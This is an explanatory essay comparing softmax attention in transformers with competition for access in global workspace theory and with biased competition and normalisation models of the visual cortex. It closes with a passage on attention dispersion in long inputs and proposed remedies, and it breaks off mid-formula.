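# Softmax attention as a competition for access

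## How an attention head divides its weight, and what competing for a workspace means

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, uses softmax attention to move information from one part of a text to another. At each point in the text, the model compares that point with the ones before it, turns the comparisons into shares that add up to one, and combines information from those earlier points in those proportions. Since the total is fixed, one word can get a larger share only if others get smaller ones. This resembles the competition described by global workspace theory, which comes from psychology and neuroscience. In that theory, contents in the brain compete for entry to a shared store, and whatever gets in becomes available to the rest of the system. Whether the two have much in common beyond the word "competition" depends on exactly what each involves.

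### Inside one attention head

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token occupies one position in the sequence, and at each position the model keeps a vector, a list of numbers that may have hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. The model is a stack of layers, and each layer reads from these vectors, computes something and adds the result back. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector at each position the residual stream. What a layer adds to it stays there unless a later layer removes it. Only the attention layers move information between positions, and the other layers work on each position separately.

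An attention layer runs several attention heads in parallel. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the original transformer for machine translation, with eight heads in a layer. Each head uses its own learned matrices to compute three shorter vectors from the vector at each position. The query encodes what to look for, the key is what queries are compared with, and the value is the content that the position passes on.

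For one query, the head then goes through these steps:

1. It takes the dot product of the query with each key (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results) and divides by the square root of the key's length. In the original model keys had 64 entries, so the divisor was 8. The result is the score of that position.
2. It puts all the scores through the softmax function, which returns one weight per position.
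3. It multiplies each value by its weight, adds up the products, and adds the sum, after one more matrix multiplication, to the residual stream at the position that the query came from.

In a model that writes text from left to right, the head also sets the score of every later position to minus infinity before step 2, so those positions get a weight of exactly zero and do not compete with the others. The value does not affect the score, so where a head fetches from is separate from what it fetches, as Elhage and colleagues stress. The heads of a layer do not compete with one another, because their outputs are added together.

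### The softmax formula

Write $s_i$ for the score of position $i$ and $w_i$ for its weight. Then

$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

where the sum runs over all the positions in the contest and $T$ is a positive number called the temperature, which is 1 in ordinary attention.

Three positions with scores 3, 1 and 0 have exponentials of 20.09, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 23.80, so their weights are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. If the second score rises to 3 and the others stay the same, the sum grows to 41.17. The first weight drops to 0.49, and the third drops from 0.042 to 0.024. The first position has the same key, value and score as before, but it loses weight because a competing score increased. The ratio between the first and third weights is still about 20 to 1, since the ratio of any two weights depends only on the difference between their scores. Raising one score therefore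 reduces all the other weights by the same fraction, in this case about 42%.

For small changes, a derivative expresses the same thing. Gao and Pavel (2017), in *On the Properties of the Softmax Function with Application in Game Theory*, write it out in full; for two different positions $i$ and $j$ it is

$$\frac{\partial w_i}{\partial s_j} = -\frac{1}{T}\, w_i w_j$$

The minus sign expresses the competition, since raising one position's score lowers the other's weight. The strength of this effect is the product of the two weights, so it is the same in both directions. In the example, before the change, a rise of 0.1 in the second score raises that position's weight by about 0.010, and some 95 per cent of this comes from the leader, which holds most of the remaining weight. Two positions with substantial weights therefore affect each other strongly, while a position with a weight of 0.001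 has little effect on any other. Once a single position holds nearly all the weight, all the products are close to zero and small changes in score barely change the weights. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that this was happening in attention with long keys. If the entries of queries and keys behave like independent random numbers with variance 1, the variance of their dot product equals the length of the key, so longer keys lead to larger scores, a more lopsided softmax and very small gradients for training. To counteract this, they divided the dot products by the square root of the key length.

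Adding the same constant to every score leaves the weights unchanged, because it multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by the same factor. Scores of 103, 101 and 100 give the same weights as 3, 1 and 0, and so do scores of −97, −99 and −100. The weights therefore depend on how much better one match is than another, not on whether any of them is good.

The temperature sets how far a given gap in scores carries. For the scores 3, 1 and 0:

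| Temperature | Weight at score 3 | Weight at score 1 | Weight at score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.29 |

As the temperature $T$ rises without limit, every weight approaches one divided by the number of positions. As $T$ falls towards zero, the position with the highest score gets all the weight, as the textbook *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) proves. Positions that tie exactly for the highest score share the weight equally. *Manifold Trajectories in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) notes that multiplying all the scores by some factor is equivalent to dividing the temperature by it. A model can therefore sharpen a head during training without changing $T$, by learning larger queries and keys. The original transformer divides the raw dot products by 8, which is equivalent to using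 a temperature of 8.

### Soft and hard winner-take-all

Maass (2000), in *On the Computational Power of Winner-Take-All*, defines a hard winner-take-all gate as a device that outputs 1 for its largest input and 0 for every other. A common variant outputs 1 for each of the $k$ largest. Softmax was designed as a softer version of this operation. Bridle, in *Training Stochastic Model Recognition Algorithms as Networks*, wanted a classifier's outputs to be positive and sum to one, and chose the name "softmax" for a function that does this, preserves the order of its inputs and generalises winner-take-all in a differentiable form. Being differentiable makes it trainable by small adjustments. In a hard gate, a small improvement in a losing score does not change the output, so the output provides no information about which adjustments would help.

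Softmax is the average outcome of a hard winner-take-all contest in which chance decides the winner, with probabilities that grow exponentially with score divided by temperature. Elfadel and Wyatt derive it this way in *The "Softmax" Nonlinearity*. Gao and Pavel describe an equivalent procedure, which adds random noise from a Gumbel distribution to each score and picks the largest result. The probability that a position wins is exactly its softmax weight. With scores of 3, 1 and 0, this noisy contest would return the first value alone about 84% of the time, the second alone about 11% and the third alone about 4%. An attention head instead returns a mix of all three values in those proportions every time.

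At any temperature above zero, every competing position keeps some weight. Here, "soft winner-take-all" means that the highest-scoring position gets the most weight and the others keep some. Maass uses the term a little differently, for a gate whose graded outputs reflect the rank of each input. Softmax weights also reflect the gaps between scores. For example, scores of 3, 2.9 and 0 rank the positions in the same order as 3, 1 and 0, but divide the weight very differently.

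The mechanism differs from the biological one too. In the neural circuits that Maass describes, the neuron that fires most often, or first, inhibits its neighbours until they stop firing, which neuroscientists call lateral inhibition. This process takes time, and the neurons act on each other directly. In a softmax head, the positions interact only through the denominator of a fraction, which the head computes once. Perhaps the closest physical analogy is the circuit that Elfadel and Wyatt designed, which divides a fixed total current among several transistors according to their voltages.

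### Competition for entry to a global workspace

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in 1988 as an account of consciousness. In this theory, the brain contains many specialised processes, for vision, language, movement control and so on, which run fast, in parallel and without awareness. They share little on their own and exchange information through a common workspace that all of them can read. As *Mind the gap* summarises Baars, information has to cross a threshold of importance to enter the workspace. Whatever enters is broadcast to every process at once, which allows a person to talk about a thing they have seen, remember it, reason about it and act on it.

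The workspace holds very little at a time. *Global Workspace Dynamics* says that it operates in cycles of 100 to 200 milliseconds and that its contents must be consistent, because broadcasts that exclude each other tend to degrade each other. For example, people shown a different picture in each eye usually report seeing one or the other, not a blend. The article says there is no satisfactory explanation for why the capacity is so small. Softmax, by contrast, fixes the sum of the weights but doesn't limit how many positions can share it.

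Stanislas Dehaene, Jean-Pierre Changeux and Lionel Naccache turned the theory into a hypothesis about neurons. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), Dehaene and Naccache restate the hypothesis that neurons with long-range connections, densest in the prefrontal, parietal and high-level temporal cortex, amplify one selected representation, sustain it and share it across the cortex. They equate being conscious of something with its entry into this network. Many philosophers would object that this leaves out what experience feels like, but comparing the workspace with attention requires only the functional part, which covers what enters the network and what happens to it next.

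About 250 milliseconds after a stimulus appears, activity either stays local and dies away or jumps to a strong, widespread and self-sustaining state. This jump, called ignition, marks the stimulus's entry into the workspace. When a stimulus is exactly at the threshold of visibility, the same image can produce either result on different trials, with little in between. *Theoretical Models of Consciousness*, a review, quotes Dehaene and Changeux as saying that in their simulations, a subset of workspace neurons becomes active and defines the conscious content, while inhibition suppresses the others and so prevents a second ignition at the same time. Stimuli that are too brief or too weak do not cause ignition.

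One of these simulations shows this competition in the attentional blink, in which people often fail to report the second of two stimuli when it closely follows the first. Maia and Cleeremans, in *Consciousness*, describe the model, which has four stages of processing. Each stimulus has its own pathway through the early stages, and at the two highest stages the pathways inhibit each other. Activity from the first stimulus spreads through all four stages, and feedback sustains it briefly. If the second stimulus arrives in that interval, it passes through the early stages normally but loses the competition at the higher stages, where the remaining activity from the first inhibits it. Arrival time has no such effect within a softmax head, where all the scores enter the same sum together.

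Maia and Cleeremans attribute the all-or-none character of access to the nonlinear dynamics of lateral inhibition, which can turn graded input into a sharp outcome. A single softmax step cannot do this. Gao and Pavel prove that at a temperature of 1 the weights never change by more than the scores do, in Euclidean distance, so a small change in scores cannot switch a head from one state to another. Any such abruptness would have to come from the network around the softmax. Large queries and keys can make the weights respond steeply to the underlying vectors, and many layers in succession might add up to something more abrupt. Dehaene and Naccache report ignition-like behaviour in the later layers of a language model.

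Maia and Cleeremans also describe a competition, but between coalitions of neurons spread widely over the brain rather than between sealed-off modules. They think the massive feedback connections at all levels of the cortex make such modules unlikely.

### Five questions for every case

"Competition" is too broad a term to settle whether two systems compete in the same way. Five narrower questions allow a better comparison, and their answers already differ between the plain softmax head and the workspace.

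1. **Who competes?** In a softmax head, the positions that the mask leaves open, each represented by its key. In the workspace, contents compete, or the coalitions of neurons that carry them.

2. **Whose budget is divided?** The total of one belongs to a single query in a single head. A position that loses there may win in the head next to it, and a transformer runs a great many of these contests side by side. The workspace has one small capacity for the whole system, so a content that fails to enter has no second workspace to try.

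3. **What do losers keep?** The position with a score of 0 in the example still sends 4 per cent of its value. A stimulus that fails to enter the workspace leaves local activity in specialised circuits, which soon fades, and the other processes receive none of it.

4. **Can nobody win?** The brain allows it: a faint or very brief image can come and go without igniting anything. Softmax has to hand out its full total whatever the scores are, even when every key is a poor match for the query.

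5. **What does the winner get?** Under global workspace theory, an audience of all the specialised processes at once. In a transformer the winning value goes, scaled by its weight, into the residual stream at one position. Every later layer can read it there, which is a broadcast of a kind, but it reaches other positions only if later heads fetch it.

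## Competition between stimuli in the visual cortex

Three decades before the transformer, neuroscientists recording from single neurons in monkeys found that objects in view compete for a neuron's response, and that attention biases this competition toward the attended object. The equations they now use to describe it are close to softmax. The main difference is an extra term in the denominator, which allows all the objects to have little influence on the response at the same time.

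### Two stimuli in one receptive field

A neuron in the visual system responds only to stimuli in a limited part of the visual field, called its receptive field. Receptive fields get larger along the pathway for recognising objects. Near the centre of gaze they measure about 0.2 degrees in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, 3 degrees in the later area V4 and 25 degrees in area TE of the temporal lobe. A large field usually contains several objects, and the neuron has only one firing rate to signal them all. Desimone and Duncan (1995), in *Neural Mechanisms of Selective Visual Attention*, therefore treat receptive fields as a resource that objects must compete for. For example, if a colour-sensitive neuron pools light over its whole field, its response may be the same for one red object, two yellow ones or three green ones.

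The biased competition account holds that objects in view activate populations of neurons that compete with each other, and that biases decide the outcome. Some biases come from the stimulus, since bright, sudden or unfamiliar things have an advantage. Others come from the task, through a short-term description of what the animal is looking for. On this view, attention emerges as many such contests are resolved, without a separate spotlight that enhances whatever it falls on.

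If that is right, attention should matter most when two stimuli share a receptive field. Moran and Desimone had found this in V4 in 1985. When a target and a distractor were both inside the field, the neuron responded mainly to the target, as if the field had shrunk around the target. Attention made no difference when one of the two was outside the field. Motter later found effects of attention with a single stimulus in the field, but only when the display contained many distractors. Desimone and Duncan suggest that the clutter had increased the competition.

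Reynolds, Chelazzi and Desimone (1999), in *Competitive Mechanisms Subserve Attention in Macaque Areas V2 and V4*, measured this competition more closely. They first recorded 18 V4 neurons in a monkey whose only task was to keep its eyes on a point. The stimuli were small bars in four colours and four orientations. The reference bar stayed the same throughout a session, while the probe bar changed from trial to trial. Each appeared in the receptive field for a quarter of a second, alone or with the other.

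One neuron fired 11.75 times a second for its reference bar and 4.51 times for a yellow probe. When both were present it fired 5.31 times, so adding a second visible object cut the response by more than half. A green probe that produced 17.80 on its own raised the response to 13.81. In both cases the response to the pair lay between the responses to each bar alone. Over all 16 probes, a weighted average described the result:

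$$\text{pair} = w \times \text{probe} + (1-w) \times \text{reference}$$

For this neuron, $w$ was 0.67. Of the 18 neurons, 16 had a $w$ between 0 and 1, and the other two had a $w$ indistinguishable from 0. If the two responses had simply added, the response to the pair would have been larger than the response to either stimulus alone.

In the second experiment, the researchers recorded 158 neurons in V4 and the earlier area V2 of three monkeys, and analysed the 124 that responded reliably to both bars. Two stimuli appeared in the receptive field and two on the other side of the visual field. The monkey had to attend to one of the four locations and release a lever when a diamond appeared there. This let the researchers keep the same pair in the receptive field and change only where the monkey attended. The table gives the weight of the probe, $w$, in each condition.

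| Neurons and stimulus pairs | Attention elsewhere | Attention on the probe | Attention on the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2, all pairs | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| V4, all pairs | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| V2, pairs with a significant effect of attention | 0.47 to 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.24 |
| V4, pairs with a significant effect of attention | 0.49 to 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.21 |

When attention was elsewhere, the two bars had about equal influence. Attention moved the response towards the attended bar, but the other bar kept between a quarter and a third of the influence over all pairs, so this is a rather mild form of soft winner-take-all. The lower rows show a stronger effect partly because they include only pairs on which attention had a detectable effect. In roughly a quarter of all pairs, the unattended bar changed the response and attention made no measurable difference.

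### Why the cell averages

Reynolds and colleagues explain the averaging with a small circuit. Each stimulus activates its own population of input neurons, which both excite and inhibit the recorded cell. If $E$ is the total excitation, $I$ the total inhibition, $B$ the cell's maximum firing rate and $A$ a constant for passive decay, the firing rate settles at

$$y = \frac{B\,E}{E + I + A}$$

Stimulus 1 contributes $E_1$ and $I_1$, and stimulus 2 contributes $E_2$ and $I_2$. When $A$ is small enough to ignore, the response to the pair is a weighted average of the responses to each stimulus alone. The weight of stimulus 1 is its share of the total input, $(E_1+I_1)/(E_1+I_1+E_2+I_2)$. An attention head's output is also a weighted average, taken over values, with weights that are shares summing to one.

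The formula also accounts for a result that surprised the researchers. In the neuron described above, the reference bar produced a larger response than 13 of the 16 probes, yet had only half as much influence on the response to the pair. In the model, inhibition increases a stimulus's weight and lowers the response to it, so a stimulus that hardly drives the cell can still strongly influence its response to a pair. A stimulus's weight is therefore partly separate from the response it contributes, much as the score in an attention head is separate from the value.

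To simulate attention, they multiplied both the excitation and the inhibition from the attended stimulus by 5. For two stimuli with equal inputs, this raises the attended one's share from 1/2 to 5/6. In 100 simulated neurons with random connections and $A$ set to 0.2, the probe's weight rose from 0.52 to 0.78 when attention was on the probe and fell to 0.18 when it was on the reference, close to the recorded values. They did not claim that the brain is wired like this circuit. At the time, nobody knew where the biasing signal came from or which cells received it, and circuits in which neurons directly inhibit their neighbours could explain the same data.

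### The normalisation model of attention

Reynolds and Heeger (2009), in *The Normalization Model of Attention*, extended this into a model of a whole population of neurons. Each neuron in it has a preferred place in the visual field and a preferred feature, such as an orientation. The model computes their responses in five steps:

1. It computes each neuron's stimulus drive, which is how strongly the neuron would respond if there were no suppression and no attention.
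2. It multiplies the drives by an attention field, which is 1 for most neurons and higher for those that prefer the attended place or feature.
3. For each neuron, it averages the multiplied drives over a wide range of neighbouring places and features. This average is the suppressive drive.
4. It divides the neuron's multiplied drive by the suppressive drive plus a constant, $\sigma$ (sigma).
5. It subtracts a threshold, and a neuron that falls below the threshold stays silent.

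The division in step 4 is called divisive normalisation. Heeger and others introduced it in the early 1990s to explain why a stimulus that does not excite a V1 neuron can still reduce the neuron's response to one that does.

Suppose that two stimuli each drive one neuron, with a drive of 10, and that $\sigma$ is 1. For simplicity, suppose also that the denominator contains the plain sum of the drives instead of a weighted average, and that there is no threshold. Each neuron then responds at 10/(1 + 10 + 10), or 0.48. An attentional gain of 4 on the first stimulus raises its drive to 40, and the responses become 40/51 and 10/51, or 0.78 and 0.20. The second neuron's response drops by more than half, even though its input hasn't changed.

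The result is different with faint stimuli. If both drives are 0.1, each neuron responds at 0.1/1.2, or about 0.08. The same gain of 4 raises the first response to 0.27 and lowers the second only to 0.07. Since $\sigma$ makes up most of the denominator, the two neurons barely affect each other, and attention works mainly as an amplifier. The neurons compete strongly only when the stimuli are strong. Reynolds and Heeger think this helps an animal, because attention can make it more sensitive to a faint stimulus on its own and protect it from distractors in a crowded scene.

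Reynolds and Heeger's main argument for their model is that it reconciles experiments that seemed to conflict. In one study of V4, attention increased responses mostly at intermediate contrasts and had little effect at high ones. In another, by Williford and Maunsell, attention still increased responses by about 20% at the highest contrasts. The model produces the first pattern when the stimulus is small and the attention field is large, and something close to the second when both are about the size of the receptive field. The stimuli in the two studies did differ in size in this way, but it is a guess that the monkeys also spread their attention differently. Reynolds and Heeger also adjusted the parameters until the curves resembled the data, without a formal fit. Their results therefore show only that one mechanism could produce both patterns.

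A similar model by Ghose and Maunsell has a setting that could turn it into a hard winner-take-all, but with that setting the model did not describe the recordings well.

### Softmax as normalisation without sigma

Write $D_i$ for the drive of competitor $i$ after any attentional gain. In the simplified form of the example, its response is

$$R_i = \frac{D_i}{\sigma + \sum_j D_j}$$

If $\sigma$ is zero and each drive is the exponential of a score, $D_i = e^{s_i/T}$, this becomes the softmax formula. A score is then $T$ times the logarithm of its drive. *Unsupervised Classifiers, Mutual Information and 'Phantom Targets'*, an early paper on softmax classifiers, describes the inputs similarly, as "unnormalised log probabilities". At temperature 1, multiplying a drive by 4 adds 1.39, the natural logarithm of 4, to its score. Raising all the drives to a power $n$ is the same as dividing the temperature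 by $n$. Reynolds and Heeger used a power of 1 in their simulations but say that fitting real neurons would require a higher one, which is equivalent to a lower softmax temperature and so to sharper competition.

The table compares the two formulas on the drives from the example.

| Drives | Responses with sigma = 1 | Responses with sigma = 0 (softmax) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 0.48 and 0.48 | 0.50 and 0.50 |
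| 40 and 10 | 0.78 and 0.20 | 0.80 and 0.20 |
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.08 and 0.08 | 0.50 and 0.50 |
| 0.4 and 0.1 | 0.27 and 0.07 | 0.80 and 0.20 |

The formulas nearly agree when the drives are strong but differ when they are weak, because without $\sigma$ only the ratio of the drives matters. This is the softmax property described earlier, that adding a constant to every score leaves the weights unchanged. In the cortical model, the total response falls towards zero as the input fades, so a later stage can tell a faint scene from a vivid one. Softmax weights don't contain this information. Competition in the cortical model also weakens when all the inputs are weak, whereas in softmax it is equally strong at every level of input.

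The difference is clearest with a single stimulus. According to Reynolds and Heeger, a neuron's response to one stimulus of contrast $c$ is proportional to $c/(c+\sigma)$, so $\sigma$ is the contrast at which the response reaches half its maximum. An attentional gain of $g$ spread over the whole area changes this to $c/(c+\sigma/g)$. If $\sigma$ were zero, both expressions would equal 1 at any contrast and gain, so attention to a lone stimulus could not change the response. But Spitzer and colleagues recorded responses about 18% higher in V4 when a monkey attended to a single stimulus in a difficult task, though not in an easier one. The 1999 circuit, in which the decay constant $A$ has the same function as $\sigma$, predicts an average increase of 17.5% with the same settings that Reynolds and colleagues had used for pairs of stimuli.

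One can also think of $\sigma$ as an extra competitor that has a constant drive and contributes nothing when it wins. Some language models add such a term to the softmax denominator.

The cortical model differs from softmax in two other respects. Its threshold can reduce a weak competitor's response to zero, while softmax always leaves the competitor a little weight. Each neuron also has its own suppressive drive in the denominator, to which near neighbours contribute more than distant ones, so competition takes place within overlapping local pools. In a softmax head, every unmasked position counts in the same sum, however far away it is.

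### Where softmax came from

The resemblance might suggest that machine learning took softmax from neuroscience, but the history points elsewhere. The formula comes from nineteenth-century physics. As nbro, a contributor to the forum AI Stack Exchange, points out, it closely matches the distribution that Ludwig Boltzmann formulated in 1868. This gives the probability that a system in thermal equilibrium is in a state with energy $\varepsilon_i$:

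$$p_i = \frac{e^{-\varepsilon_i/kT}}{\sum_j e^{-\varepsilon_j/kT}}$$

Here $T$ is the physical temperature and $k$ is a constant. This is softmax with minus the energy as the score, and the "temperature" of a softmax is named after $T$.

Bridle was working on speech recognition at a British defence laboratory when his paper naming softmax appeared in 1989. He wanted to train neural networks in the same way as the statistical models that engineers already used. The paper cites the Boltzmann machine, a neural network based on Boltzmann's distribution, as a source for the training objective but not for the softmax formula. Bridle writes of the networks he proposes that "this is engineering, not biology", and the paper's fifteen references are about speech, statistics and neural networks, with none about vision.

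The dates also suggest that Bridle did not borrow from the vision models. Heeger's normalisation model appeared after Bridle's paper, and the versions with attention came later still. One possible source was early enough: Stephen Grossberg's 1973 work on competitive neural networks, from which Reynolds and colleagues took the equation for their circuit. However, Bridle does not cite Grossberg either.

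Softmax entered neural attention through machine translation. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio trained a network that, for each word it produced, used softmax to divide weight among the words of the source sentence. The original transformer kept the softmax but computed the scores that go into it differently. The word "attention" comes from psychology, and the idea of selecting relevant input may owe something to it, but there is little reason to think models of the visual cortex influenced the formula. People in both fields probably needed to turn a set of strengths into relative shares, and dividing by the total is the simplest way.

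Some researchers have since tried to make deep learning more like the brain. *SoftHebb* (2021) builds soft winner-take-all networks out of standard deep-learning components and trains them with a Hebbian-like rule, in which each connection changes according to the activity at its two ends. The aim is efficient learning on chips that imitate neurons. Such networks make it more plausible that a cortical circuit could carry out something like a softmax, but they don't make an attention head a model of the cortex, since the head's queries, keys and values have no obvious counterpart in such a circuit.

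### From a local contest to access

A stimulus that wins in V4 gains most of the control over some neurons' responses, which is much less than entering a workspace. In the recordings, the two bars competed even when the monkey was attending to the other side of the visual field and neither bar was relevant to the task. Each still accounted for about half of the response. Such competition occurs throughout the visual cortex at once, including between stimuli the animal is ignoring.

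Duncan, Humphreys and Ward (1997), in *Competitive brain activity in visual attention*, propose how the separate contests could produce a common result. In their integrated competition hypothesis, objects compete within many systems, such as those for colour, shape, location and eye movements, and an object that gains an advantage in one system tends to gain it in the others. They illustrate this with an existing model called SLAM. Suppose a red O is on the left and a green X is on the right. If red wins among the colour units, it supports the units for "red O" and "red on the left", which in turn support O among the shape units and left among the location units. Eventually most systems are working on the same object, and the person can report its colour, shape and position together. This fits experiments in which people showed interference when naming properties of two different objects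 at once, but not when naming two properties of one object.

Further evidence comes from patients with damage to one side of the brain, who often notice a single object on the opposite side but miss it when another object appears on the same side as the damage. Duncan and colleagues report that this problem, called extinction, follows damage to many different areas, as one would expect if a disadvantage in any one contest spreads to the rest. If only one area controlled attention, only damage to that area should cause extinction. The spread is limited, however, since some patients neglect one side in one sense but not in another. In one experiment, irrelevant sounds drew visual attention to their side, but irrelevant sights had no such effect on hearing.

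An object that has won across most of these systems is much closer to access as global workspace theory describes it, although here the agreement emerges from many local contests and does not require a central store. Maia and Cleeremans connect the two ideas, describing a brain-wide competition that the prefrontal cortex biases by keeping a goal active even when distractors arrive. The temporal areas that recognise objects can hold an image briefly, but the next input overwrites it. Attention improves a stimulus's chances in this global competition, but a salient unattended stimulus can still win.

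A softmax head is local in the same sense as a patch of V4, but it lacks the links that connect patches. A win in one head can affect other contests only in later layers, through the residual stream.

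## A head trained to find the largest item, and why its weights spread out

Softmax divides by a sum over all the positions open to the head, and each new position makes that sum larger. A thousand poor matches can together take most of the weight from one good match, even if each scores much lower than it does. As the number of positions grows, every weight therefore falls towards zero, which is called dispersion (also attention fading or dilution).

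### The largest of 16 items and of 16,384

In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025) studied dispersion in a small network with a single attention head. Each item in a set had a random priority between 0 and 1 and one of ten class labels, and the network had to name the class of the item with the highest priority. Since the random query carried no information, the head only had to give the top item most of the weight.

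The researchers trained the network on sets of 5 to 16 items and then tested it, unchanged, on larger sets. The accuracies below are averages over ten training runs. The last column shows the average distance between the two highest priorities, which is 1/(n + 1) for n random numbers between 0 and 1.

| Items in the set | Accuracy | Average distance between the top two priorities |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 98.6% | 0.06 |
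| 64 | 94.3% | 0.02 |
| 256 | 81.3% | 0.004 |
| 1,024 | 53.8% | 0.001 |
| 4,096 | 22.6% | 0.0002 |
| 16,384 | 12.4% | 0.00006 |

On the largest sets, the network's accuracy was close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. With 16 items, the head put nearly all its weight on the largest item, but as the sets doubled in size, the weights became more equal.

Dispersion is probably not the only cause of the decline. In a larger set, the highest priorities are also closer together, and the head has to give different scores to items whose priorities differ by less than one part in ten thousand. Veličković and colleagues note that the top item does not always get the highest score in large sets. In those cases, even a hard winner-take-all rule would pick the wrong item.

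They also looked for the effect in Gemma 2B, an open language model from Google, by asking it for the maximum of a sequence of numbers and making the sequence longer. They measured the entropy of the weights in the first layer,

$$H = -\sum_i w_i \log w_i$$

which is 0 when one position has all the weight and log n when n positions share it equally. (All logarithms here are natural.) Entropy rose with the length of the sequence. This is weaker evidence than the accuracy figures, because the ceiling of log n rises too, and because nobody has shown that heads in the first layer are the ones that find the maximum.

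### Why every weight must fall

Suppose every score lies between a lower limit $m$ and an upper limit $M$ that don't depend on the number of positions. Call the difference $\delta = M - m$ the score spread. We can then prove from the softmax formula, in four short steps, that the weights must disperse.

1. The numerator of the weight $w_k$ is at most $e^{M/T}$, since no score exceeds $M$.
2. The denominator has $n$ terms, each at least $e^{m/T}$, so it is at least $n\,e^{m/T}$.
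3. Dividing the largest possible numerator by the smallest possible denominator gives $w_k \le \frac{1}{n} e^{\delta/T}$.
4. Dividing the smallest possible numerator, $e^{m/T}$, by the largest possible denominator, $n\,e^{M/T}$, gives $w_k \ge \frac{1}{n} e^{-\delta/T}$.

Both limits are a constant divided by $n$, so doubling the number of positions halves them. As $n$ grows, the top position may keep a much larger weight than each other position, because the ratio between two weights depends only on their scores. Its weight still falls, because the total is divided among more positions.

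This is not specific to the exponential function. *Limitations of Normalization in Attention Mechanism* (Mudarisov, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) proves the same 1/n behaviour for any smooth positive function of the score, as long as the head divides by the total and the function does not depend on the number of positions.

### From one head to a whole transformer

The lemma assumes that the scores are bounded, and Veličković and colleagues prove that in a transformer they must be. A vocabulary is finite, so the vectors entering the first layer come from a finite set. A continuous layer that works on each position separately maps a closed and bounded set of vectors to another closed and bounded set. An attention layer outputs weighted averages of its values, and an average cannot lie outside the range of its inputs, however many positions it covers. Queries and keys therefore stay within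 fixed limits at every layer, and so do their dot products. For any threshold $\epsilon > 0$, all the weights in a head fall below $\epsilon$ once $n$ exceeds $e^{\delta/T}/\epsilon$.

Each of the theorem's assumptions suggests a possible way to keep the weights from spreading out. The finite vocabulary matters only because it bounds the inputs, and rotary position encodings preserve that bound because they rotate queries and keys without changing their length. A discontinuous layer could separate inputs that a continuous one must treat alike. The theorem covers only heads that attend to the whole input, because when a head attends only to a fixed window of recent positions, the number of positions competing for weight stays bounded. The temperature must be above zero, since at zero the highest-scoring position gets all the weight. It must also stay fixed as the input grows, and the most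 widely used remedies relax this last condition.

Dispersion must eventually cause errors. A set might contain one high-value item and $n-1$ copies of a lower-value one. Once the high-value item's weight is too small for the computer's number format to register, the head returns the same output as it would for a set containing only the copies, so it must answer wrongly for one of the two sets. In a deep transformer, the residual stream still holds the high-value item at its own position, but if all the heads have dispersed, none can carry it to the position where the model produces its answer.

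### How much room the measured scores leave

The theorem does not give a length at which any of this happens, since that depends on the spread. Veličković and colleagues ran Gemma models on a code file of about 4,000 tokens and found an average spread across heads of 5.69 in the 2B model and 5.82 in the 7B model. The largest spreads were 14.78 and 32.74, respectively.

The most favourable arrangement for a top position is to have every rival at the bottom of the range. At temperature 1 its weight is then

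$$w = \frac{e^{\delta}}{e^{\delta} + n - 1}$$

| Positions | Spread of 5.82 (Gemma 7B, average) | Spread of 14.78 (Gemma 2B, largest) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 4,096 | 0.08 | 0.998 |
| 16,384 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003 | 0.72 |

A head with the average spread can single out one position among 16 but not among 4,096. Its top position's weight falls to one half at about 340 positions. With a spread of 14.78, this happens at 2.6 million positions, and with 32.74, at more than 160 trillion. The theorem holds for every such head, but it doesn't meaningfully limit the sharpest ones at present input lengths. Typical heads cannot pick one position out of a long text, though many of them may serve other purposes, such as averaging over a passage.

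Real heads do worse than this table shows, because the other positions do not all have the lowest score. If ten positions score one point below the top, the top position gets at most 0.21 of the weight, regardless of the spread of scores or the length of the text.

Several things keep models from learning larger spreads. Veličković and colleagues prove that the spread cannot exceed a limit set by the magnitudes of the query and key matrices and of the vectors they act on, so a sharp head needs large weights in its matrices, and models with large weights tend to overfit. Noise in the training data also discourages extreme scores, and once a head is sharp on the training lengths, the gradient that would push the losing scores lower almost vanishes.

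### Adjusting the temperature to the entropy

Veličković and colleagues try adaptive temperature as a remedy. The head computes its weights once, measures their entropy, and, if the entropy is high, computes them again at a lower temperature. They chose the temperatures by fitting a curve to cases in which the right item did not get the highest score.

Lowering the temperature this way, without retraining the network, raised accuracy from 53.8% to 57.7% at 1,024 items and from 12.4% to 14.0% at 16,384. The gains are statistically reliable but modest. A lower temperature sharpens the head's existing ranking, so it cannot help much where a wrong item outscores the right one. The fitted curve never multiplies the scores by more than about 2.4, so they remain bounded and the lemma still applies.

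The method did better when the model could learn to use it. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 2B on thirty algorithmic tasks written out as text, with adaptive temperature in every head, and the resulting model beat the ordinary version on nearly all of them. Exceptions included heapsort and bubble sort, whose long inputs probably went beyond the range they had fitted the curve to. They describe the method as ad hoc and think research should look beyond softmax, for example to functions such as entmax that give low-scoring items exactly zero weight, or to attention whose weights need not add up to a fixed total.

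### Multiplying the scores by log n

Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, proposed the simpler change of multiplying every score by the logarithm of the number of positions. This lowers the temperature as the text gets longer, so the theorem no longer applies.

Suppose that one position beats $n-1$ equal rivals by a gap $g$, and that the head multiplies all scores by $c \log n$. The top position's exponential is then larger than each rival's by a factor of $e^{g c \log n}$, which equals $n^{cg}$. Its weight is

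$$w = \frac{n^{cg}}{n^{cg} + n - 1} \approx \frac{1}{1 + n^{1-cg}}$$

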